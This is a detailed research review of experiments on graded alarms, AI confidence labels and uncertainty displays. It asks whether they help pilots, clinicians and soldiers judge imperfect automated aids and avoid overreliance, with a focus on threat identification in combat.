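Sorkin and colleagues tested their idea in an experiment described by Colcombe (2006) in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*. Participants did a continuous tracking task while making diagnostic decisions with the help of an alarm. The alarm was either binary or had four states, ranging from silence to "urgent signal". Grading made no difference to the tracking, but when the tracking was hard, participants made better decisions with the four-state alarm.

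*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) found a similar benefit in simulated flight. Forty students kept an aircraft level and managed its fuel while an engine alarm occasionally went off. They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it to see more information about the engine. The probability of an engine malfunction was 10% for some participants and 90% for others.

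Graded alarms made these decisions more accurate, mainly when malfunctions were rare. They had no effect on response bias, so the gain didn't come from people acknowledging more or fewer alarms. A grade adds little when nine alarms in ten are real, because it makes sense to check them all, but when only one in ten is real, most checks are wasted unless something helps people choose which alarms to check.

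An older experiment by Shurtleff (1991) is closer to combat identification, though participants identified polygons as friends or foes. They did better with four- or eight-stage alerts than with a binary alert. Performance did not differ significantly among four, six and eight stages, which suggests that using more than four stages adds little benefit.

### Traffic alerts in a simulated cockpit

Graded alerts brought almost no benefit in Colcombe's own four experiments, which come closest to cockpit conditions. Each experiment tested 12 student pilots, who averaged about 100 flying hours. They watched a traffic display on which a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and had to click on any that would come within three nautical miles of their own. In the first two experiments they also had to steady a drifting cursor with a joystick. In the other two they instead worked out changes in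 heading, altitude and airspeed from numbers they heard (third experiment) or read on the screen (fourth).

An imperfect alert helped participants spot conflicts. The binary version marked a predicted conflict with red or the spoken words "conflict conflict". The graded version added a middle stage, orange or "traffic traffic", for aircraft due to pass at about three or four miles. Only half of these cases were conflicts that required a click.

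Colcombe expected the middle stage to let a busy pilot finish the other task before turning to the traffic. In the second experiment, pilots did take longer, responding to middle-stage conflicts 12.9 seconds after the aircraft appeared, compared with 9.8 seconds for the same conflicts under the binary alert. In the third, the times were 10.9 and 7.4 seconds. The differences in the first and fourth experiments were not statistically significant.

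But the delay did not help the other task. Tracking was no better during middle-stage alerts than during the same events under the binary alert. In the third experiment, pilots got 84% of the arithmetic right around middle-stage alerts and 88% in the matching binary trials, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The graded alert also did not make pilots better overall at telling conflicts from safe passes in any of the four experiments.

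Graded alerts also failed to remove the drawback of a low threshold. When most alarms are false, people respond to them slowly or ignore them (the "cry wolf" effect). Between the first and second experiments, Colcombe lowered the threshold, which cut the binary alert's misses from 10 to 4 per 80 aircraft and raised its false alarms from 10 to 16. The lower threshold seemed to slow responses only when the alert was graded, and the evidence for this was weak.

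In the second experiment, pilots tracked better and detected conflicts more accurately with the low threshold. The abstract reports that more false alarms made tracking worse, which contradicts the dissertation's results.

Wickens and Colcombe also report no benefit from a third alert level in two experiments with student pilots (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*). Wickens supervised Colcombe's dissertation and the designs are nearly the same, so this provides little independent confirmation.

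Colcombe gives two likely reasons for the poor result. The pilots could always see the traffic, so they could judge a conflict without knowing how likely the alert was to be right. The decision was also simple. *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System for the Cockpit Display* (Xu, Wickens and Rantanen, 2005) offers some support for the second reason. It compared pilots who had an imperfect conflict alert with pilots who had none. About half of those with the alert depended on it and benefited, but only on difficult problems.

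A third possible reason is that about half of the aircraft in Colcombe's experiments were conflicts, whereas Clark and Bustamante found the largest benefit when malfunctions were rare. A fighter pilot on a patrol among mostly friendly aircraft is closer to the rare case. It is also harder for the pilot to judge a contact's identity from its position on a screen than it was for Colcombe's pilots to judge whether two paths would meet. Both differences make graded alerts more promising for threat calls than for traffic alerts, but none of these experiments tested threat calls in a fighter.

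### Ignoring the middle and obeying the top

The main objection to graded alerts is that people may treat them as binary, ignoring the lower stages and obeying the top one. Responses to ordinary alarms make this plausible. When an alarm is right about half the time, many people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be correct, which is called probability matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that as the share of correct alarms rose from 50% to 90%, the share of participants who responded to nearly every alarm, rather than matching, rose from 8% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were correct, many more participants ignored nearly all of them.

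Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared three-stage and binary alerts, with and without the chance to check them against other information. When people could not cross-check, they responded to nearly all the top-stage alerts but used probability matching for the middle stage, responding about as often as those alerts were true. The graded alert was especially useful here because the stage was the only clue to whether an alert was true.

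A later experiment in Berlin tested whether a fourth stage would help further. Sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies while an automatic system inspected a new container every six seconds. They could send a container for repair but could not inspect it themselves. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty. The experiment compared four versions of the system, which were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones ($d'$ = 1.7) and differed only in their thresholds. In the table, the three- and four-stage versions count "no alert" as a stage, and the last two columns give average ranks among the 59 participants with complete data.

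| Alert | Predictive value of each alert stage | Rank for sensitivity (higher is better) | Rank for misses (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 43% | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Three stages | 29%, 88% | 23.0 | 39.9 |
| Four stages | 18%, 50%, 88% | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Binary, high threshold | 69% | 51.6 | 14.0 |

The high-threshold binary alert did significantly better than every other alert on both measures. Although the system itself missed more faulty containers, people using it missed fewer because they obeyed all its alarms. The four-stage alert improved sensitivity over the low-threshold binary alert, but the three-stage alert did not improve it significantly. The two graded alerts did not differ significantly from each other.

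Most people simplified the four-stage alert, and many in effect used it as a binary alert with a high threshold. Ten of the 14 participants who used it ignored nearly all the lowest warnings, and half responded to nearly all the middle ones.

So the objection largely holds when people have only the alert to go on, but simplifying is also sensible in that case. Participants who couldn't inspect a container couldn't judge it better than the system did, and probability matching made them do worse. With the invented binary alert from earlier, a pilot who responds to a random 42% of alerts catches about 20 hostile contacts and wrongly picks out 27 others. A pilot who responds only to the upper stage catches 30 and wrongly picks out 5. A binary alert with a higher threshold would give the same result and be easier to learn.

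The case for a middle stage is stronger when the pilot can check the contact. A single high threshold would leave 20 of the 50 hostile contacts unmarked. The lower stage marks 77 contacts, including 17 of those 20, and a pilot could investigate them with another sensor or a call to a controller. No version flags the other 3. Colcombe's pilots, who could see the traffic, neither ignored middle-stage alerts nor obeyed them at once. They took longer to respond, but the extra time did not make them more accurate.

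People may stop checking at the top stage even when they can. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people become more likely to follow alarms without checking as the alarms' predictive value rises. This saves time, and it is usually right when 86% of upper-stage contacts are hostile. But 5 of the 35 are not hostile, and a pilot would be most likely to fire on those without looking further. A graded alert may therefore reduce overreliance on weak calls while increasing it on strong ones.

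A recent experiment suggests that middle stages can also do harm when the system is very accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to find knives, guns and other forbidden items in baggage images. They used a binary alert and a graded one with four messages ("Safe", "Possible safe", "Warning" and "Danger"). When the system was right 90% of the time, the students' average sensitivity with the graded alert was 1.87, well below the system's 2.56, while with the binary alert it was about 11% above the system's. Zhou suggests that following such an accurate system would have been enough and that the extra messages caused confusion.

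The result is fragile because it rests on 18 valid datasets, six at each level of accuracy. One or two unusual participants could have produced much of the drop. Zhou recruited 21 people and explains only one of the three missing datasets. At 70% and 80% accuracy, performance did not differ significantly between the two alerts, so the data don't support Zhou's advice to prefer graded alerts for less accurate systems.

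### Telling the pilot what a stage means

A pilot who sees an orange symbol has to know how often orange alerts are right. The Berlin participants practised on 100 containers with feedback after each one, and then saw how many of the system's diagnoses at each stage had been correct. Pilots would rarely get that much feedback on real contacts, so the display or their training would have to tell them how accurate each alert level is.

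Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which figures are the most useful. Sixty students controlled a simulated swarm of drones and looked for people in the drones' photographs, with the help of an imperfect threat detector. They could see either the flight display or the photographs, but not both, and each switch took half a second. The alert was binary, so the experiment concerns how to describe an alert and not how many stages it should have. Each participant learned one kind of figure about the detector, shown here for its less reliable version:

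| Figure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | Share of all the detector's answers that were right | 74% |
| Predictive values | Share of alerts with a real threat; share of silences without one | 54%; 92% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | Share of threats that set off an alert; share of threat-free cases that did not | 87%; 69% |

People who were told the hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores. Those rates are hard to use because a person must combine them with the base rate to work out what an alert means, and Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate. People who were told the predictive values or the overall success rate scored higher, with no significant difference between the two groups.

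The improvement came from better use of time, as no group was better at detecting threats. When the less reliable detector gave no alert, participants who knew its predictive values left the photographs unchecked 84% of the time, compared with 38% for those who knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Checking less often gave the first group more time for flying. Knowing the predictive values did not significantly change how often participants followed an alert without checking it, so the experiment is weak evidence that such figures would stop a pilot from accepting a wrong threat call.

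Still, predictive values are better labels for the stages of an alert. In the invented example, the upper stage contains 30 of the 50 hostile contacts, a hit rate of 60%, but 86% of the contacts in it are hostile. A pilot who mistook the 60% for the chance that an upper-stage contact is hostile would think the call much weaker than it is. The same mistake would make a lower-stage call seem stronger than it is, since that stage has a hit rate of 34% but only 22% of its contacts are hostile.

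## Does showing confidence stop people following an aid when it is wrong?

Showing confidence sometimes stops people following an aid when it is wrong. The best evidence is a simulator experiment in which pilots who could see an aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls in icing. In later experiments, students and clinicians agreed less with low-confidence advice than with high-confidence advice, but there is no good evidence that their decisions became more accurate.

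### When low confidence should prompt a check

If an aid is right 75% of the time, its user needs to know which quarter of its answers to reject. The overall figure can't identify them because it is the same for every answer. With a separate confidence figure for each case, the user should be able to judge when to accept the advice and when to look for other evidence.

Showing confidence can stop people following an aid when it is wrong only if its confidence tends to be lower in those cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this property metacognitive sensitivity. A calibrated aid can lack it. For example, an aid that is right 75% of the time could display 75% every time, which wouldn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. An aid with the same overall accuracy would have this property if it displayed 95% on half its cases and 55% on the other half, and was right at those rates.

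The user also has to read the figure, act on it, and have something better than the aid to go on when its confidence is low. Suppose a user follows all the high-confidence advice and decides the low-confidence cases alone. Compared with always following the aid, the change in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = q\,(u - a)$$

where $q$ is the share of cases with low confidence, $a$ is the aid's accuracy on those cases and $u$ is the user's accuracy on the same cases. With the second aid, $q$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 55%. A user who gets 70% of those cases right gains 7.5 points and reaches 82.5% overall, which is better than always following an aid with 80% accuracy. A user who gets 55% of them right gains nothing, and one who gets 45% right loses 5 points.

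*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing confidence did not improve decisions, because users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. A pilot may have the same problem, since a radar return too noisy for the classifier is probably too noisy for the pilot as well. The pilot's accuracy on such a contact would depend mainly on evidence the classifier lacked, such as a controller's report.

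Marusich, Files and colleagues set similar conditions in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory. Accurate confidence measures have to exist, and people have to be able to use them. The paper also gives a reason to want confidence displays in combat, where an AI's reliability can change quickly. People's trust tends to lag behind such changes, whereas a confidence figure can change with each case.

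### Wrong advice in an icing simulator

Two experiments on aircraft icing tested what pilots do when an aid is wrong. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot normally recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back and reducing the flaps. If the aid names the wrong surface, following its advice can therefore make the stall worse.

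*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the first experiment. Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The researchers randomly assigned the pilots to three groups. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended what to do. The information was right 70% of the time.

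Both displays helped when the information was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures don't separate the two displays, and 89% is eight ninths rounded, so it may come from very few approaches. If the figures hold, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in 39% of cases overall, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid.

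Wrong information caused fewer errors with the status display than with the command display. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display when pilots must react immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when a wrong action would have very serious consequences or pilots have more time. A threat call is closer to a status display because it identifies a contact and leaves the response to the pilot. But a decision to fire can be urgent and also have very serious consequences if it is wrong, so the advice doesn't settle which display to use.

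The icing project's next goal was to stop pilots from relying too much on the aid, and its planned interface included a continuously updated display of the aid's reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested that idea with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence, which could be high, low or variable.

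The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which discusses the experiment, reports that these pilots showed less automation bias when the advice was wrong.

The reversals are the most relevant part of the result for anchoring, because the pilots had acted on one diagnosis and then gave it up. But if their response to icing was wrong, they soon saw some sign of it in the aircraft's behaviour, which made it easier to change course. A fighter pilot can change their mind about a contact while still tracking it, but cannot undo a missile hit.

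Many of the pilots with the graph said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which meant also rejecting it when it was right. That was still a good rule in this experiment, because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, while high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time. The pilots could therefore benefit from the graph without examining the evidence, by doing the opposite of what a low-confidence aid recommended. A threat classifier's confidence may rarely separate right advice from wrong so clearly.

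### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the clearest contrary result. In its experiment, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and adjusted for local conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of the missions. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

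Sixty-seven participants saw a label showing whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They knew from training that these labels meant 60% and 90%, and the aid was right at those rates. The other 64 saw no label.

The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much of the aid's reasoning people could see. On half the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighted the vehicles' features. On the other half, it also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which local conditions it had counted, so an attentive participant could notice, for example, that the aid had missed the rain. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the missions on which the advice was right, so that people would not reject advice as soon as they saw any mistake.

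The labels made no significant difference overall. Participants who saw them accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice about as often as those who didn't. Decision time, workload, trust and usability ratings did not differ significantly either.

People accepted more of the aid's advice when it was labelled "highly confident" than when it was labelled "somewhat confident", whether the advice was right or wrong. They took longer over "somewhat confident" advice and found those missions harder, so they may have checked it more, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than they were with "highly confident" advice.

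The 2024 researchers point out that low-confidence advice differed in accuracy between the studies, which could explain much of the conflict with McGuirl and Sarter. The table shows what happens to people who follow a simple rule without checking anything. It assumes two possible answers and equal numbers of high- and low-confidence cases, which matches the vehicle experiment but simplifies the icing one.

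| Experiment | Aid right at high confidence | Aid right at low confidence | Accuracy if people always follow | Accuracy if people follow high and reject low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing (2006) | 89% | 25% | 57% | 82% |
| Uninhabited vehicles (2024) | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Rejecting all low-confidence advice adds 25 points in the first case and subtracts 10 in the second. In the vehicle experiment, people who saw the label could do better than by always following the aid only if they were right on more than 60% of the low-confidence missions.

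The researchers suggest that the number of tasks may also explain the difference. People had a second task in the experiments where graded alarms helped, but only one task here. Someone with less time to check may depend more on a confidence label. That would favour confidence displays in a cockpit, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common. Seeing the aid's certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage did not help people use the aid better.

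Transparency worked better than the confidence labels. With the more detailed display, people accepted more right advice, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But they also became more inclined to agree with the aid overall. Neither technique helped people reject more of the wrong advice, which is the main thing a display would have to do to prevent another mistaken shootdown.

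### Clinicians reading breast scans

Low confidence also made clinicians more cautious, but it is unclear whether this made them more accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images alone, then four rounds of ten with an AI that was 81% accurate overall. In the first round with the AI, they saw only its diagnosis. The second round added a probability for each of the three diagnoses, and the last two also marked the suspected tumour's location.

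The researchers counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence and compared both confidence levels with the round that showed no probabilities. When confidence was low, clinicians' trust fell by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points, both on five-point scales. The researchers estimated that clinicians also spent about 50% longer on each image. High confidence had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although the researchers write in the abstract that it "substantially increased trust".

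The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but the published numbers don't support this well. The reported drop in accuracy was 1.5 points at high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points at low confidence (p = 0.675). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. If both p-values were right, the margin of error would be about thirty times as large at low confidence as at high. For trust, agreement and time, the margins at the two levels are nearly equal, and swapping the two p-values for accuracy would make the accuracy margins nearly equal too. The p-values were therefore most likely swapped, which would mean that the only significant drop came at low confidence.

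Even then, the low confidence figure may not have caused the drop. The AI was probably less confident on harder images, where clinicians might have disagreed more, taken longer and made more mistakes even without seeing a probability. All the clinicians did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison. The vehicle experiment avoided both problems by randomly assigning labels to missions within fixed proportions, and by comparing people who saw labels with people who didn't.

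### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Many studies of confidence displays measure trust, usually with a questionnaire. Others measure agreement (how often people accept the advice) or the accuracy of the final decision. Any of these can change without the others changing.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing an AI's confidence changes how much people trust it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs for high-stakes decisions, and people reported the largest change in trust when they saw the AI's confidence levels. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the model's confidence in individual predictions had very little effect on trust, while its stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had much more. It also describes an experiment in which confidence helped people match their trust to the model, but this alone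 was not enough to improve their joint decisions.

Changes in reported trust are also a poor guide to what people will do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that falls in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, for example, people rated the AI as less trustworthy after it made errors, but their reliance on it fell by less. Six studies are too few for a firm conclusion, and most did not measure how behaviour changed after an error. Still, if pilots said after a simulator trial that they trusted low-confidence threat calls less, that would be only weak evidence that they would reject a wrong one.

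Pilots who agree with an aid less often don't necessarily make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. A label such as "possible hostile" could have the same effect if pilots discounted the aid's right and wrong calls equally.

Sometimes people should agree with the aid more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37% of the time on their own and 50% after they saw an AI's answer. The researchers had told them the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If it was equally accurate in the experiment, participants would have done far better by accepting every answer. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

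### When high confidence discourages checking

A high confidence figure, like the top stage of a graded alert, can discourage people from checking, so they may miss the errors the aid makes at high confidence. In the vehicle experiment, wrong advice was four times as common at low confidence as at high, but people were less likely to reject wrong advice when confidence was high.

The same thing can happen when people look for targets. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that when an aid was 75% confident that a target was present, people reported one in 63% of the higher-quality radar images that had no target, compared with 36% without an aid. The aid's confidence was accurate, so people had good reason to report targets more readily, but they also made more false alarms.

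High AI confidence may also weaken the doubts that would lead people to check its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was less certain. The AI's certainty affected these ratings more than the correctness of its advice did. The difference in ratings is small, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's self-confidence moves toward the AI's.

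People don't always defer to a confident AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly reject an AI's confident accusations. A "hostile" call is a kind of accusation, so a high confidence figure might make some pilots more sceptical, though accusing a person is very different from identifying a radar contact.

None of these experiments tested anchoring directly, since none varied whether people saw the advice or the evidence first. People can be right to agree more with confident advice and to resist later evidence more. Suppose a pilot sees "hostile, 90%" and then gets the controller's report from the graded-alert example, which is five times as likely if the contact is non-hostile as if it is hostile. The pilot should still put the chance that the contact is hostile at 64%.

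If such calls are right only 25% of the time, as with the Air Force's targeting program after its change of sensor, the probability that the contact is hostile after the same report is about 6%. A pilot who believed the display and reasoned perfectly would still think the contact was probably hostile. This would look like anchoring, even though the pilot had given the new report the weight it deserved. Training the pilot to resist anchoring would not correct the mistake, and the high displayed confidence would give the pilot no reason to check.

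## What happens when uncertainty is shown to people identifying targets?

In most experiments on identifying targets, showing people uncertainty changed how readily they answered "hostile". There is less evidence that it helped them tell hostile targets from others, although fighter pilots classified more objects correctly with one such display.

### Fighter pilots and the evidence behind a suggestion

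In the experiment closest to a cockpit threat call, fighter pilots classified objects using three displays. One showed only text about the object, with no automated help. A second added the system's suggested class for the object. A third also added graphs of the sensor values behind the suggestion, together with historic values and their uncertainty.

A graph can show a pilot which of the measurements behind an identification is weak, unlike a label such as "airliner, 70%". Suppose a system suggests "airliner" because a contact has held a steady height and speed for three minutes. A graph could show that the readings were precise only for the last 20 seconds, so the steady flight is less certain than it sounds. The pilot would then know to keep watching the contact's height.

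The pilots made the most correct classifications with the fullest display and trusted it most, but it gave them slightly more work. They took longer with either aided display than with text alone, although in a questionnaire they generally thought that such an aid would help them decide faster after more training.

The fullest display added the sensor values and their uncertainty at the same time, so pilots may have done better because they could see the sensor values rather than the uncertainty. A higher number of correct answers would show that the display reduces overreliance only if the pilots caught more of the system's mistakes, and they may instead have accepted more of its correct suggestions.

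The pilots' confidence in their decisions did not differ between the displays, even though their accuracy did. A pilot's confidence would therefore be a poor way to judge whether a new display had helped.

Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports a similar trade-off from tests of prototypes with operators in several fields. Explaining a system's reasoning and showing how well it performs can improve operators' decisions and help them trust it to the right degree, but may also increase their workload and the time they take to decide.

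### Air-defence operators who assumed the worst

Experienced operators became more suspicious, but not more accurate, when they saw how uncertain their sensor data was. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) gave 22 air traffic operators a few minutes to identify and prioritize each object in an air-defence task. Only one of the two groups saw the uncertainty. Line thickness on a graph showed how accurate the sensor values were, a semi-transparent circle showed where the object might be, and a number from 0 to 1 gave the quality of its track.

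Operators who saw the uncertainty gave objects higher priorities and labelled more of them "hostile" or "suspect" than operators who did not see it. They also needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They took no longer and reported no more workload, but they were no more confident, and their numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms did not differ significantly from the other group's.

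This looks more like a change in response bias than in sensitivity, although neither hits nor false alarms rose significantly. Part of the shift may have appeared in the use of the "suspect" label. The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate change in accuracy. If each group had 11 people, a difference had to be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

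The smaller number of attempts is harder to interpret. Operators with the uncertainty display may have reached the right identity more directly, or they may have settled on one too early. Settling too early would be a drawback in a technique meant to keep a pilot's judgment open.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts prepare for the worst case when safety is at stake. That can be sensible. If a missed hostile aircraft is $k$ times as costly as a false alarm, an operator should treat a contact as hostile when

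$$P(\text{hostile}) > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With $k = 4$, the threshold is 20%. Suppose an operator puts the chance that a contact is hostile at 10%, learns that the height and speed readings are poor, and raises the estimate to 30%. The operator should now treat the contact as hostile, even though it probably isn't.

The same reasoning often leads to the opposite conclusion for a pilot about to fire. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as letting an enemy go, $k$ is one quarter and the threshold is 80%. The pilot should then hold fire if doubt lowers the probability that the contact is hostile from 90% to 70%. A display that makes operators more willing to label contacts hostile could therefore help them monitor the sky but be harmful if it had the same effect on pilots deciding whether to shoot.

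### A rifle-mounted aid that can only confirm friends

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the results of a Canadian project on an aid that, like IFF, can confirm a friend but not an enemy. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies.

A soldier using the aid needs to know how often a missing reply means an enemy. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, whose experiments Bryant describes, tested whether people use that information well. They calculated the response bias that would give the best results and compared it with the bias participants actually showed. If shooting a friend and missing an enemy are equally costly, the ideal value of $c$, the measure of response bias, is

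$$c_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of targets without a reply that are enemies and $d'$ is the person's sensitivity.

For someone with a $d'$ of 2, the ideal $c$ is 0 if half the targets that don't reply are enemies. If 80% are enemies, the ideal $c$ is about −0.7, a clear leaning toward "enemy". Someone who stays at −0.3 then relies on the aid too little, and someone at −1.2 relies on it too much.

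A change in response bias can therefore be the correct reaction to learning how reliable an aid is. Among 100 targets that don't reply, 80 of them enemies, shifting the bias from 0 to −0.7 raises correct decisions from 84 to 89, but it also raises the number of friends shot from about 3 to about 8. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as missing an enemy, the ideal bias returns to 0. Whether reliance on an aid is "appropriate" depends on how bad each kind of error is, and commanders have to decide that before anyone can test a display.

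In the first Toronto experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability on their own. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their trust did not match its true accuracy well. When told its true reliability, participants trusted and relied on it appropriately. Because the researchers measured reliance through response bias, this shows that people adjusted how readily they fired, not that they got better at telling enemies from friends.

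Another experiment varied how participants activated the aid and how it gave feedback. Both affected trust, but generally not reliance. The researchers concluded that a manually operated aid should confirm that it has been switched on. Otherwise, a soldier could mistake an unsent query for an unanswered one.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways to display the aid's reliability. They compared a pie chart, filled in proportion to the reliability, with a random mesh that broke up and dimmed as the reliability fell. They also compared building the reliability into the signal that identified the target with showing it separately. Participants had higher sensitivity with the mesh. Their reliance on the aid was closer to the ideal when the reliability was built into the signal.

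Showing identity and reliability together may help because a person can take in both at a glance. With separate displays, the person has to look in two places and combine the information, and a busy person can skip the reliability display. The mesh may help because a weak signal looks weak before the viewer interprets it, whereas with a pie chart the viewer has to judge what "two thirds full" means for this target.

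People who spend less effort reading the aid could have more attention for the target's uniform and weapon, which would raise sensitivity. Sensitivity may also rise for a statistical reason. If reliability varies between targets, a person who leans toward "enemy" only when the aid is reliable will separate enemies from friends better overall than one who leans the same way every time. The results Bryant reports don't establish which of these possible explanations is right.

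Changing the format doesn't always help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found no benefit in the dot-judging task described earlier, in which they compared formats such as ratings and percentages. They point out that people with an aid often fall well short of the statistical ideal. If a person's errors and the aid's are independent, the best they can do together is

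$$d'_{\text{together}} = \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{aid}}}$$

A person with a $d'$ of 1.5 and an aid with a $d'$ of 2 could reach 2.5 this way. The result doesn't contradict the Toronto finding, because a mesh that breaks up is quite different from a percentage. But it is a reason not to expect much from a new format alone.

### Soldiers who lost their caution about distant targets

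In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) found little evidence that uncertainty displays reduced soldiers' errors overall. For distant targets, the displays seemed to remove the soldiers' usual caution about answering "enemy".

The researchers recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29. They excluded four because of discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three because eye tracking suggested drowsiness. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked toward the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some figures wore a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others wore a blend with as little as 51%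 of the correct pattern.

Each soldier used three displays. One showed only a plain box around the target. The other two added a simulated threat estimate above the box, from 0 ("100% friendly") to 100 ("100% enemy"). One of these showed the estimate as a bar filled in proportion, and the other as a row of ten dots, with three filled for an estimate of 33. The estimate changed ten times a second, fluctuating less and becoming more accurate as the target approached. These fluctuations showed the uncertainty, using a technique called a hypothetical outcome plot, which presents a series of possible values instead of an average with an error bar.

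The target's appearance and distance clearly affected soldiers' error rates. Soldiers were wrong about 48% of the time with the 51% blends, 30% with the 65% blends and 27% with pure patterns. They were wrong about 40% of the time with targets that started far away and 30% with those that started nearer. Gardony and colleagues had expected the threat estimates to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, but they found little evidence for either.

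Soldiers were cautious about pure patterns, answering "enemy" only 34% of the time, but those answers were usually right. The table shows estimated error rates for these targets.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
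| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

At 50 metres, "enemy" answers were much more reliable than "friendly" ones with every display. At 75 metres, this was still true with the box alone, but the difference almost disappeared when soldiers saw a threat estimate. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that soldiers trusted the estimate more when a target was hard to see. They think soldiers were otherwise cautious about answering "enemy" because of their military training to avoid friendly fire.

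The displays may have changed sensitivity ($d'$) as well as response bias. For distant targets, a rough conversion of the error rates, assuming half the targets were enemies, gives hit rates of about 45% with the box, 61% with the bar and 58% with the dots. The corresponding false-alarm rates are about 10%, 39% and 29%, so $d'$ falls from about 1.2 with the box to 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots. For nearer targets, the same calculation gives a higher $d'$ with the bar and dots than with the box. These opposite effects could explain why the displays made so little difference overall.

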